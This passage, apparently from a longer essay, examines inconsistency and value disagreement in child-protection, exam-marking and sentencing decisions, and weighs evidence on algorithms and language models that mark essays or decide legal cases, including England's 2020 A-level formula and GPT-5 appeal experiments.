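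Some investigators may remove more children because they see more danger in the same home, or because they tolerate less of it. *Mechanism Reform* (2024), by Baron and another group of co-authors, suggests that differences in judging danger matter. They estimated how well each Michigan investigator handled different kinds of case, then simulated exchanging cases between them. In the simulation, unnecessary removals fell by 10%, and fewer children were left in homes where someone later maltreated them. Exchanging cases probably would not reduce both mistakes if investigators differed only in how cautious they were overall, so some are probably better than others at judging particular kinds of family.

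Values also appear to matter, and they may influence how much risk people see. Rami Benbenishty and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making in child protection*, gave a description of the same family to 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain. Practitioners' general attitudes to child welfare, such as how far they favoured removal, were associated with both what they recommended and how much risk they thought the child faced. A caseworker who strongly values keeping families together may sincerely see less danger in a home than her colleague does.

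### Examiners with the same answer

English exam boards test their examiners while marking is under way. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that senior examiners first agree a "definitive" mark for selected answers, known as seeds. The board then mixes the seeds into each examiner's ordinary work, typically at a rate of about 5%, and the examiner marks them without knowing which they are. This is close to a permanent noise audit, and examiners have good reason to take the marking seriously.

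Schools Week reported that examiners were 95% likely to give the definitive mark for a question in physics but only 50% likely to do so in English. Some of the gap arises because a one-mark calculation leaves less room to disagree than a thirty-mark essay. An English examiner also has to decide how much credit to give an original argument with two factual errors, which the marking scheme may not cover.

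Small differences in marking individual questions can add up or cancel out over a whole qualification. The 2018 update of Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* therefore estimated how likely a student was to receive the definitive grade. The probability was about 96% in mathematics but only 52% in combined English language and literature. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of England's grading system, says that at 50% you might as well toss a coin to decide whether the grade on a certificate is definitive. Ofqual found that consistency was stable between 2013 and 2017 and similar to that in other countries. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, it described marking as generally good.

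The "definitive" mark is the senior examiners' judgment, and another senior team might have chosen a different one. Seeding can show that an examiner departs from this standard and, over many seeds, whether she is consistently harsh. A board could correct for consistent harshness by adding a mark to each of her scripts, but an examiner who undervalues original essays and overvalues tidy ones is harder to correct.

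Experiments can measure how far teachers disagree by giving them the same essay, even if it has no definitive mark. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011), Hunter Brimi had 73 American teachers mark one essay after training in a shared scoring method. Their marks ranged from 50 to 96 out of 100.

That range could come from harsh and generous teachers who agree about which essays are good. In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016), Sue Bloxham and colleagues asked six university assessors in each of four subjects to rank the same five assignments from their subject. Nine of the twenty assignments were ranked best by one assessor and worst by another. Differences in harshness cannot explain this result, because a harsh assessor can still put the best essay first. When asked what distinguished good work from bad, the assessors used different criteria and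 interpreted shared ones differently.

Schools in England can ask an exam board to review a mark, and Ofqual counts a grade as challenged even if the school queries only one paper (Ofqual, *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation*). According to EdCentral's summary of Sherwood's figures, there were around 330,000 challenges in 2024, and reviewers found 220,000 marking errors and changed almost 75,000 grades. The share of challenges that led to a grade change can't be applied to all students, because schools tend to challenge grades that look wrong or lie just below a boundary. Ofqual has since published data on the marks changed after the summer 2025 exams, and Sherwood says these data make the accuracy of marking clearer (*What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, 2025).

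Review figures leave out much of the disagreement over values, because since 2016 Ofqual has told reviewers to correct marking errors but not to replace one reasonable academic judgment with another. For example, a reviewer adds marks if the examiner overlooked a correct paragraph, but if the examiner gave an original essay 14 and the reviewer would have given it 16, the 14 should stand as long as it was reasonable. Seeding, by contrast, counts any departure from the definitive mark, whatever its cause.

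### Separating facts from values

Doherty and colleagues describe a way to distinguish people who have different policies from people who apply the same policy unsteadily. A researcher records many judgments by each person and fits a statistical formula to them, showing how much weight the person gives to each feature of a case. For two people who judge the same cases, the correlation between their judgments is approximately

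$$r_a \approx G\,R_1 R_2,$$

where $G$ measures how closely their two formulas agree, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how consistently each person follows her own.

Suppose two caseworkers have identical policies ($G = 1$), but each applies hers with a consistency of 0.7. Their judgments would correlate at only 0.49, the same as those of two perfectly consistent caseworkers whose policies correlate at 0.49. The first pair need help applying the policy they share, while the second pair have a real difference to discuss. A consistency of 0.7 is not unusually low. In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, insurance managers choosing whom to hire scored between 0.45 and 0.70.

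The formula counts everything it fails to capture as inconsistency. If a caseworker notices that a child is afraid of her uncle, and the researcher hasn't recorded the fear, a careful decision will look erratic. Even a clear difference between caseworkers' policies doesn't show whether they disagree about what helps children or about what matters most for them.

People's explanations of their decisions don't reliably show how they weighed the factors involved. In another study, 42 university teachers set salaries based on descriptions of colleagues, and 40 also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, the weights calculated from their decisions predicted their other decisions better than the weights they had stated. Similarly, a judge may sincerely say that she puts rehabilitation first even though her sentences follow the offender's record.

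A more direct test would ask judges to estimate a burglar's chance of reoffending under each possible sentence before choosing one. The researcher would then give every judge the same estimates and ask them to sentence the burglar again. If their sentences moved closer together, differing predictions had caused some of the original spread. Judges who still disagreed might hold different values, or different beliefs about something else, such as whether the sentence would deter other burglars. The researcher would have to hold those beliefs constant too before attributing the remaining disagreement to values.

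## What human inconsistency shows

Some scholars think that so much disagreement is itself a reason to let machines decide. In numbered steps, their argument is:

1. People decide these cases inconsistently, so the same burglar, child or essay can get a different answer from a different official.
2. It is unjust to treat people differently when nothing relevant distinguishes their cases.
3. A machine treats identical inputs alike.
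4. Therefore, if a machine is no worse than people in other respects, it should decide.

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, defends most of this in *Algorithms Eliminate Noise*, an online discussion with Chang from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He objects to noise because it is unfair and its harms add up. A burglar who serves a year too long is no better off when another serves a year too little. Sunstein also cites studies of bail in which an algorithm did better than judges.

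Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, goes further and defends an autonomous system for sentencing. He would have people write the program from a theory of just punishment rather than train it on past sentences, because he thinks courts have long punished too harshly and a trained system would learn to do the same. He expects such a program to weigh many factors more reliably than a judge and so to come closer to the just sentence. He concludes that, all else being equal, courts ought to use it.

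*Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) describes a more modest proposal, made by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao in 2018. An algorithm would learn from judges' past sentences and show each judge what she and her colleagues usually give in similar cases. She could depart from that figure, but would have to give reasons for her sentence either way. Chiao expects sentences to move closer together as a result. He accepts the first two premises but proposes an advisory tool.

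Premise 3 is about identical inputs, but different cases can have identical inputs. If two burglars have the same age and record but only one has just found work, a system with no field for employment will give them the same sentence. Thomsen answers that programmers can use a theory of punishment to decide which fields they need, and that a judge can fill in those that call for judgment, such as whether there are mitigating circumstances. But judges may disagree about whether a burglar's youth is mitigating, and the sentence would then depend on which judge filled in the field.

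*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, argues that they overlook how AI differs from traditional programming and how it might amplify some kinds of noise. The language models that reversed their advice when someone reworded the question are an example. A system that reads the case file as free text may not satisfy premise 3 exactly, as a fixed formula does.

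### What would count as doing better

The conclusion applies only if the machine is "no worse in other respects", and someone has to be able to check that. Ryberg (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* that nobody can yet check whether a machine meets this condition.

He starts with tools that predict reoffending, which can't be judged on accuracy alone because some errors are worse than others. A Covid test that keeps a healthy person at home for a few days does less harm than one that tells an infected person she is well. Suppose a tool is wrong about 30 of 100 burglars, calling 25 of them dangerous and 5 safe, while judges are wrong about 35, calling 10 dangerous and 25 safe. The tool is more accurate, but the judges may still be doing better if a needless year in prison is worse than failing to flag someone who later shoplifts.

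One possible test of a machine that sets sentences itself is whether it gives the same sentences as judges. Ryberg rejects this test because judges make mistakes. If bias leads a judge to give eight months where she would otherwise have given six, a machine that gives six has done better than she did.

Ryberg prefers to ask which sentence is better according to the best ethical theory of punishment. But philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories offer little guidance on how many months anyone should serve. Retributivists, who think punishment should match what offenders deserve, can say that burglary deserves more than shoplifting and less than armed robbery. A country could respect that order whether it gave burglars two weeks or ten years. Ryberg accepts that a machine that gave every offender a life sentence would plainly be worse than a judge. But he thinks we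 lack the theory to say which did better when a judge gives eight months and a machine gives six. The same problem arises if the machine only advises judges, because we would then have to compare the sentences they give with and without its advice.

To get round this, the philosopher Thomas Douglas has suggested the Expert Agreement Criterion, which uses the mean or median of the sentences that experts on punishment would support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing*, Ryberg welcomes the idea but replies that in some cases the experts' theories are too undeveloped to yield a mean or median.

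Chiao thinks we should compare machines with existing courts, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that we cannot tell whether a change is an improvement unless we know what it is supposed to bring us closer to. That seems right, but it applies to both sides. Someone who cannot say whether a six-month sentence is better than an eight-month one cannot claim that machines outperform judges or that judges outperform machines. Cox (2026) likewise gives opponents of machines a new reason to doubt that machines decide better, and gives supporters a new reason to doubt arguments that favour people because of how they explain decisions.

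### When less variation is an improvement

A supporter of the argument might try to avoid Ryberg's problem by pointing out that noise can be measured without knowing the right sentence, so perhaps a court can be sure that reducing noise is an improvement.

Ryberg (2023) explains why this does not follow. Suppose three judges would give the burglar 18, 24 and 30 months, and a system like Chiao's brings them to 22, 24 and 26. If the right sentence was 12 months, the sentences were too long by 6, 12 and 18 months before the change and by 10, 12 and 14 after it, a total of 36 months both times. The system has only shifted four months of prison from a burglar before the harshest judge to one before the most lenient. Ryberg thinks sentences may in fact be too long across the board, since many theorists of desert believe that courts punish too severely.

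The result changes if each extra month of undeserved prison is worse than the one before. Squaring the errors is one way to represent this, and it gives

$$6^2 + 12^2 + 18^2 = 504, \qquad 10^2 + 12^2 + 14^2 = 440,$$

so the narrower spread is better. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's equation for error also uses squares, which is why reducing noise always counts as an improvement in their framework. Ryberg doubts that anyone could justify such a scale for punishment and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has defended one. Thomsen, however, says that many theories of just sentencing treat large deviations as disproportionately bad, especially when the sentence is too harsh. Thomsen's view has some appeal. Many people would think it worse for one man to serve two undeserved years than for two men to serve one each.

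If the right sentence lies within the judges' range, narrowing the range can reduce the total error even if the errors aren't squared. For example, if the right sentence is 20 months, the total of the three errors falls from 16 months to 12. So how much a court gains by reducing noise depends on how wrong its average sentence is, which people disagree about.

### A different kind of decision

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the claim that people decide badly and machines decide better the "Awful Human Argument". They think it wrongly treats a machine as a human decision-maker without the flaws, because people and machines decide in fundamentally different ways.

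Machines tend to give more weight than people do to whatever is easy to quantify. A system can count the burglar's convictions more easily than it can record that he apologised to the woman whose house he broke into, so the convictions may come to dominate. People also have emotions, which Solove and Matsumi think can help them notice what matters in a case, although emotions can also distort their judgment. And people can pursue conflicting goals without applying one rule throughout. A university may want to treat applicants consistently, make exceptions for unusual talent and admit a varied class, and its admissions officers can do a little of each. Solove and Matsumi think machines do poorly when asked to be inconsistent in this way.

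These are good reasons to expect a machine to miss things, but they don't show that its decisions can't be compared with a judge's. Both set the number of months the burglar serves. Solove and Matsumi themselves say that machine decisions can be better or worse depending on the circumstances and the goals. They add that a sentence, unlike a verdict, does not necessarily have a correct answer, a view close to Ryberg's.

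Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and citizens have obligations that come with their roles, and that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI always reaches the experts' conclusions. Bracanovic (2026) takes the opposite side in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, using Peter Singer's ethics to argue that belief in irreplaceable human judgment may be unfounded. Susienka's objection is more persuasive for sentencing, where the offender stands in front of the judge, than for an exam script marked by a stranger.

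### Error or several acceptable answers

Noise is *unwanted* variation, so somebody has to decide which variation is unwanted. At the event held by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang said that "one person's noise is another person's bias." A parent who forbids a teenager to go out during a Covid outbreak and allows it three weeks later, when infections are falling, looks inconsistent but has responded to a relevant change. Chang concluded that we can't call two decisions inconsistent until we have judged that the differences between the cases don't matter.

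Sunstein replied that noise audits give different people exactly the same case, so differences between cases cannot explain the results. This answers Chang's example, but the philosopher John Tasioulas, who chaired the discussion, then asked about cases where the values at stake support a range of eligible sentences rather than one correct sentence. He asked whether variation is also unwanted when a lenient judge and a strict judge choose different sentences within that range. Sunstein said it was. Chang disagreed, saying that a judge's discretion seemed important to her where the range is small.

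Chang's theory of parity supports her answer, since judges who commit to different values in a case like the burglar's need not be making a mistake. Solove and Matsumi reach a similar view without relying on parity. They suggest that inconsistent decisions may reflect differing values in society or ambivalence about an issue.

Parity cannot excuse every disagreement, however, and researchers could use three tests to find the variation it does not excuse.

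The first is to give the same judge the same case twice, as researchers would to measure occasion noise. If she gives the burglar prison in March and a community order in June, differences in values between judges cannot explain it. She might have changed her commitment in the meantime, which Chang's theory allows, but then she should be able to say so when a researcher shows her both sentences. If the difference surprises her, it is probably noise.

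The second test is whether decisions vary with something irrelevant, such as a football result or the order of the files. A judge's priorities should not depend on whether her team won. Chang pointed out that a judge who is too harsh before lunch may be nearer the right answer afterwards, when he is in a good mood, and Sunstein accepted this. The test can therefore show that a difference between two sentences has a bad cause, but not which sentence is wrong.

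The third test is whether an answer falls outside any defensible range. Suppose a panel of experienced lawyers, who have not seen the judges' answers, agrees that anything from 12 to 24 months would be defensible for the burglar. Ten judges then give him 9, 14, 15, 16, 18, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 36 months. The 9 and the 36 are errors by the panel's standard, and they account for about four-fifths of the variance. A court could remove most of its noise by correcting those two sentences without changing the other eight.

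In the first case of Partridge and Eldridge's experiment, the twelve harshest judges all gave sentences at least seven years longer than those of the twelve most lenient. Anyone defending all of these sentences would have to say that seven more years in prison made a sentence neither better nor worse. That is very hard to believe, which suggests that much of the disagreement among judges is either error or a real dispute in which one side is mistaken. Smaller differences are easier to defend, and Ofqual already accepts some small differences in marking when schools ask for a review.

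### The luck of the rota

Suppose all ten judges in a courthouse pass these tests. They are steady, they don't let football affect their sentences, and they stay within the defensible range. Six would send the burglar to prison, and the other four would give him a community order. Each would decide conscientiously, but the court assigns cases at random, so he has a 60% chance of going to prison before anyone opens his file.

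This is the hardest point for defenders of human discretion to answer. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman et al., 2021) describes sentencing as "in part a lottery" for this reason. When Tasioulas suggested that both sentences might be within the eligible range, Sunstein replied that it is a "scandal" if one man gets five years and another three with no difference between them. He thought a range helps only by making the gap smaller. He gave asylum as another example, since the outcome can depend on which judge hears the claim.

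Chang answered that life is full of luck. Whether a child runs in front of your car is also luck, and it can decide whether a drive is uneventful or ends in a death. But no public body put the child there, whereas the court set up the rota and could change it. Tasioulas suggested that being sentenced by a particular person, with a particular disposition, may be a valuable kind of human interaction, but the burglar might not value it when he can't choose the person.

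Whether the burglar has a real complaint depends on what is wrong with unequal treatment. Ryberg distinguishes absolute proportionality, which is about how severe a punishment a crime deserves, from relative proportionality, which is about how its punishment compares with others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Ryberg quotes, holds that if everyone gets exactly what they deserve, the comparisons between them are also fair. That works if each crime deserves one particular sentence. But if the burglar deserves any sentence within a range, he and another man with the same record can get different sentences that are both deserved. In that case, he has a real complaint only if equal treatment matters in its own right.

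Most people would probably say that equality between offenders matters, but it cannot matter above everything else. Ryberg imagines a man who has received twenty years for a minor theft. If equality always came first, the next petty thief would have to get twenty years too. Equality also cannot be only a tie-breaker, because then the slightest improvement in the average sentence would justify enormous differences between offenders. We have to weigh equality against improvement in the average sentence, and Ryberg knows of no theory that explains how.

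How much weight equality deserves also seems to vary between the three domains. Marks are partly for comparing students, so a student whose essay another examiner would have marked higher has lost a fair comparison. In foster care, parents whose child an agency removes can fairly object that another investigator would have let her stay. Equality seems to matter less when the agency chooses between an aunt and a nearby foster family, because it owes the girl a home that suits her, whatever home it finds for the next child. Sentencing falls somewhere between marking essays and choosing a home.

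### A rule, an average or an open lottery

Even a strong claim to equal treatment does not by itself justify letting AI decide, because there are other ways to stop outcomes from depending on who happens to be on duty, or to make the rota fairer.

A rule is the most direct way to reduce inconsistency. If a guideline sets a community order for a third burglary by someone under 25, the burglar gets one whichever judge hears the case. A machine would apply the rule more uniformly than ten judges, but most of the consistency would come from the rule. The drawback is that a rule treats people alike only in the respects it mentions, and someone has to choose those respects and rank the values behind them.

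A court could also have several judges decide each case separately and take the average. If one judge's sentences vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent judges varies by

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging the sentences chosen by three judges would reduce the 4.3 years of system noise in Clancy and colleagues' study to about 2.5 years, and averaging those of nine judges would reduce it to about 1.4. The judges would have to write down their answers before talking to one another. Sunstein points out that group discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already leaned, so two panels that talk first may end up further apart than two single judges.

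Averaging suits marks and prison terms, but nobody can average prison with a community order, or an aunt with a foster family. A panel can only vote. If 60% of judges favour prison, a majority of three randomly chosen judges will send the burglar there with probability

$$3(0.6)^2 - 2(0.6)^3 = 0.648,$$

or about 65%. With nine judges the figure is about 73%. If judges are evenly split, it stays at 50% however large the panel is, provided it has an odd number of members. Panels therefore do least about luck in the cases that divide judges most.

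Thomsen would average theories of punishment instead of judges. Suppose we give a 45% chance of being true to a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30% to one that recommends 180 days and 25% to one that recommends 135. The weighted average is

$$0.45 \times 30 + 0.30 \times 180 + 0.25 \times 135 \approx 101 \text{ days}.$$

Every offender in the same position would get the same 101 days. Thomsen adds that a proper version would have to account for how bad it is, under each theory, for a sentence to be too long or too short. Someone would also have to set the percentages, which is itself a value question. And 101 days is not the right sentence under any of the three theories, so a court would find it hard to explain to the offender why it was right for him.

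An open lottery would be more honest than the rota. The court would announce that prison and a community order were both acceptable, then draw one at random. Chang denies that two options being on a par could itself permit this, but she leaves room for outside reasons, and fairness between offenders might be one. A lottery would not make outcomes more equal, because a burglar randomly assigned to a judge already has the same chance of prison as the next one. It would only guarantee that nobody's prejudice affected the odds and that both results were defensible. People who would be appalled to see a judge draw lots for a man's freedom have reason to be uneasy about a rota that does something similar before the hearing.

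If equal treatment is what matters, a rule is better where people can write a good one, and an average of people's judgments is better where the answer is a number. Equal treatment is a reason to use a machine only for applying the rule or calculating the average. Neither method suits foster placement well, but the claim to equal treatment is also weakest there.

### One choice repeated in every case

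A machine would remove the differences between sentences in similar cases, but it would also make all those sentences depend on a single choice, which is risky when that choice is open to dispute. Suppose 1,000 burglars in a state have cases like this one, and 60% of judges favour prison. The judges will imprison about 600 of them, while a machine that ranks prison first will imprison all 1,000. If prison later proves to have been the wrong choice, the judges will have made about 600 mistakes and the machine 1,000. If prison was right, the judges will have made about 400 mistakes and the machine none.

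Solove and Matsumi make the same point about bias, which they think does less harm when it is inconsistent. A biased algorithm applies its bias to everyone, without the occasional leniency a person might show. Sunstein concedes that we might prefer noisy human judgment to an algorithm that is free of noise but stupid or biased. He regards this as a reason to improve the algorithm, and he has a point, since a state can correct one setting more easily than it can retrain several hundred judges.

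But first it has to notice the mistake, and uniform decisions make some mistakes harder to notice. Economists could estimate how removal affects children in Illinois and Michigan only because some investigators removed children whom others would have left at home. If a machine had made the same choice for every such family, there would have been no comparison group. A state that imprisons all 1,000 burglars will learn nothing from them about how they would have done on community orders. It could deliberately vary some of the machine's decisions to find out, but then chance would again determine how some people are treated.

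Thomsen's own doubts about automated sentencing are political. In some countries, he argues, politicians win votes by promising longer sentences, and judges use their discretion to soften the effect. Removing the judges would make sentences harsher even if the official policy stayed the same. The people who commission the program would face the same pressure to be severe, so the program might follow a theory of punishment at least as harsh as the existing one. He still thinks automated sentencing is desirable in theory, but concludes that "it may well be the case that we ought not to try".

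## How machines have done when they mark or judge alone

No court has tested Thomsen's sentencing program, but in 2020 England used a formula to decide A-level grades, which universities use to choose students. Several American states use software to score most of their pupils' essays, and in experiments researchers have had language models decide appeals and pass sentence.

Most of these trials measure whether the machine's decisions match those of the people who usually decide. Some also measure whether it gives the same answer to the same case twice. Neither result shows that the machine made a defensible choice when values conflicted. For example, if examiners give tidy essays too many marks, a machine that matches their marking will do the same.

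### England's A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid. Students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers sent the exam boards a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The teachers were generous, and their grades would have made about 38% of A-level results A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

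Ofqual therefore adopted a formula that it called the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. For most classes it worked like this:

1. The formula took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years, usually the last three.
2. It compared this year's students with those earlier students on their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and raised or lowered the expected grades if this year's class was stronger or weaker.
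3. It handed out the expected grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.
4. It adjusted the grade boundaries so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years.

The first two steps fit in one line. For any grade, let $C$ be the share of the school's past students who got it. Let $q$ be the share that national data would predict from this year's GCSE results and $p$ the share they would predict from the earlier students' results. If $r$ is the proportion of this year's students with GCSE records, the school's expected share is

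$$P = C + r\,(q - p).$$

Suppose a school has 20 students taking history, all with GCSE records, and 10% of its past students got an A. National data predict that 25% of this year's class would get an A, compared with 20% of the earlier classes. The school's expected share of As is 10 + (25 − 20) = 15%, or three students. Unless the final adjustment moved a boundary, the student ranked fourth would get a B at best, even if her teacher had given her an A and she would have earned one in the exam. If nobody at the school had recently got an A* and the GCSE results predicted no change, the best student could not get one.

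Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual let students in classes of about five or fewer keep their teachers' grades. Classes of up to about fifteen got a mixture of the teacher's grade and the formula's. For larger classes, Ofqual used teachers' rankings of their students but not their grades. The exception for small classes made statistical sense, but private schools tend to have smaller classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' more generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, though the exception may not explain the whole gap.

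Students got their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade but in 3.5% of cases by two or more, and had raised 2.2%. After four days of protests, the government abandoned the formula. Students then received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

The 39% measures disagreement with teachers, and since teachers had generally been too generous, many of those reductions may have been right. Nobody can say which ones, because the students never sat the exam. Ofqual had tested the formula on the students of 2019, but it had no teachers' rankings for them, so it used the order of their real exam marks instead. This made the test too easy, because no teacher can rank a class exactly as an exam would. The formula was almost perfectly consistent, since it would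 have produced the same grades every time from the same records and rankings.

People objected to the value choice. Ofqual told schools in its *letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that the model would maintain standards "both between centres and over time". A student who applied to university in 2020 with an honest B had reason to want comparable grades, since other schools might have given a similar student an A*. But to keep national results comparable, the formula treated each student as the successor of whoever had held her place in the ranking before, without using any of her work. An email in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set released under freedom-of-information law, had warned that students would be judged on their school's past results "and not on individual merit", and that the method would hurt schools that were improving.

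Ofqual was a public regulator that had consulted on its plans and chosen its rule in advance, as defenders of fixed rules recommend. Public support still collapsed once the rule produced individual grades. The replacement was also a value choice, since it gave individual students the benefit of the doubt and gave up comparability with students of other years.

### Essay engines in state tests

Essay-scoring software at least processes the student's own words. The first such program, Project Essay Grade (1966), predicted human scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). An investigation by Todd Feathers for Vice found that by 2019 at least 21 American states were using automated scoring in their tests. In 18 of them, people checked only a sample of the essays,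 typically 5% to 20%.

The engine that Texas introduced in late 2023 learned from about 3,000 human-scored answers. It gives each new answer a score and a confidence rating, and refers the answer to a person if the rating is low or the answer is unusual, for example full of slang. This referral system works, and it accounts for much of the quarter of answers that people review. But it responds to uncertainty about the score, so if human scorers have always marked down original essays with two factual errors, the engine can score the next one with high confidence and never refer it.

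Researchers usually report agreement between an engine and human scorers as a quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two scores}}{\text{average squared difference under random pairing}}.$$

Suppose a person gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and an engine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3. They differ by one point on one essay, so the average squared difference is 0.25. If we paired the two sets of scores at random, that average would be 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

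This measure can be very high even when the engine makes the errors that matter most here. If the engine matches the human score on 980 of 1,000 essays but gives each of the other 20, all unusually original, two points too few, the average squared difference is only 0.08. If random pairing would again give about 2, kappa is 0.96.

An engine can also give high scores to bad essays. In *Stumping e-rater* (2002), Donald Powers and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS invited people to try to fool its engine. One of them wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them over and over, and got the top score. In 2012, ETS researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali reported that e-rater and human scorers agreed closely for most groups on two large admissions tests, but that the engine scored test-takers from mainland China higher than people did. Engines have improved since, but high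 average agreement with human scorers still doesn't guarantee that an engine scores each group, or each kind of essay, as a person would.

### Language models as markers

A school can ask a general language model to mark essays without training it on scored examples, which makes automated marking much cheaper to set up. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, which reviews research on models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA, describes the earlier findings as "mixed and inconclusive". *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that how closely machine and human marks agree depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A university therefore can't rely on a good result from another university, or on its own result from before it changed the prompt.

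Some results are very good. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes how Eric Posner, a law professor there, had ChatGPT mark a contracts exam he had already graded. Although he gave it little guidance, he reported "a very high correlation" between its grades and his own. But the correlation would be perfect even if a model gave every student exactly ten marks fewer than the professor. That wouldn't matter where students are graded against each other, but with a fixed pass mark, some students the professor had passed could fail.

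The strongest evidence for automated marking comes from French language certificates. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), automated scorers did better than human raters on every measure, and combining several scorers by vote improved the results further. On a second set of essays, the human raters did worse and the automated scorers did slightly better. The automated marks showed no bias by gender or native language.

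The same study compared two groups of essays, those on which human raters agreed and those on which they disagreed. Where the raters agreed, the machines seemed to apply the marking criteria precisely. On the disputed essays, the machines still relied on linguistic features, while the human raters seemed to draw on other information as well. If value conflicts are more common among the disputed essays, a machine could mark the full set better than people do and still miss what people notice in those essays. The researchers suggest combining human and machine marking.

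Writing style can also distort marks. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had GPT-4 and people compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A marker with that preference would favour a fluent student who got the facts wrong over an accurate student who is still learning English. Rickard Stureborg, Dimitris Alikaniotis and Yoshi Suhara (2024) had OpenAI's models of the time rate summaries of news articles. The models often gave the same summary different ratings, and changes to the prompt that wouldn't matter to a person affected the scores. They also favoured more predictable text, which could lower the mark of an essay with an original argument.

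Both experiments used short texts and models that have since been replaced, so they show what to test for but little about how current models would mark an exam. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) still treats stability as a critical problem, particularly how agreement and bias shift when a model marks each quality of an essay separately instead of giving one overall mark. The format also matters to the value conflict, because separate marks let people decide how much originality counts, while a single overall mark leaves that weighting to the model, and people may never learn what it was.

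### Appeals decided by GPT-4o and GPT-5

No court lets a language model decide cases like the burglar's alone, so the evidence on judging comes from experiments. In *Judge AI*, published in January 2025, Posner and Shivam Saran took an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and repeated it with a language model. Each judge had read one of four versions of an appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Comparing them shows which of these two features changes the outcome.

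Posner and Saran gave the versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the earlier research had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law should apply to a car accident. In the versions set in Wyoming, courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied where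 the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, hardly better than tossing a coin. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges were swayed by sympathy to a statistically significant degree this time, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an article on the French site Developpez. The other models varied widely. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine article, lists their scores:

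| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

This result is impressive for the best models and embarrassing for the judges. But the test asked for a legal answer that the researchers could mark right or wrong, so we can learn little from it about what a model does when the values leave the answer open. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also have been deliberate, since a standard gives judges some discretion and they may have used it to avoid results they thought unjust. Posner and Saran suggest that this apparent weakness is really a strength. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the errors were deliberate, but judges also made errors in the Wyoming versions, where the rule left them little discretion.

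In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir tested the conflict between rules and justice more directly. They ran six experiments with short descriptions of cases, about 50,000 decisions in all, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two values, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

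Suppose such a model had to sentence the burglar under England's three-year minimum, which allows an exception for exceptional circumstances. The model might send him to prison regardless of his new job if told to apply the statute, or disregard the statute if told to do justice. A judge would probably try to follow the statute and still do justice, by asking whether his youth and his job together were exceptional enough. Whoever writes the model's instruction has already settled that conflict, perhaps without noticing.

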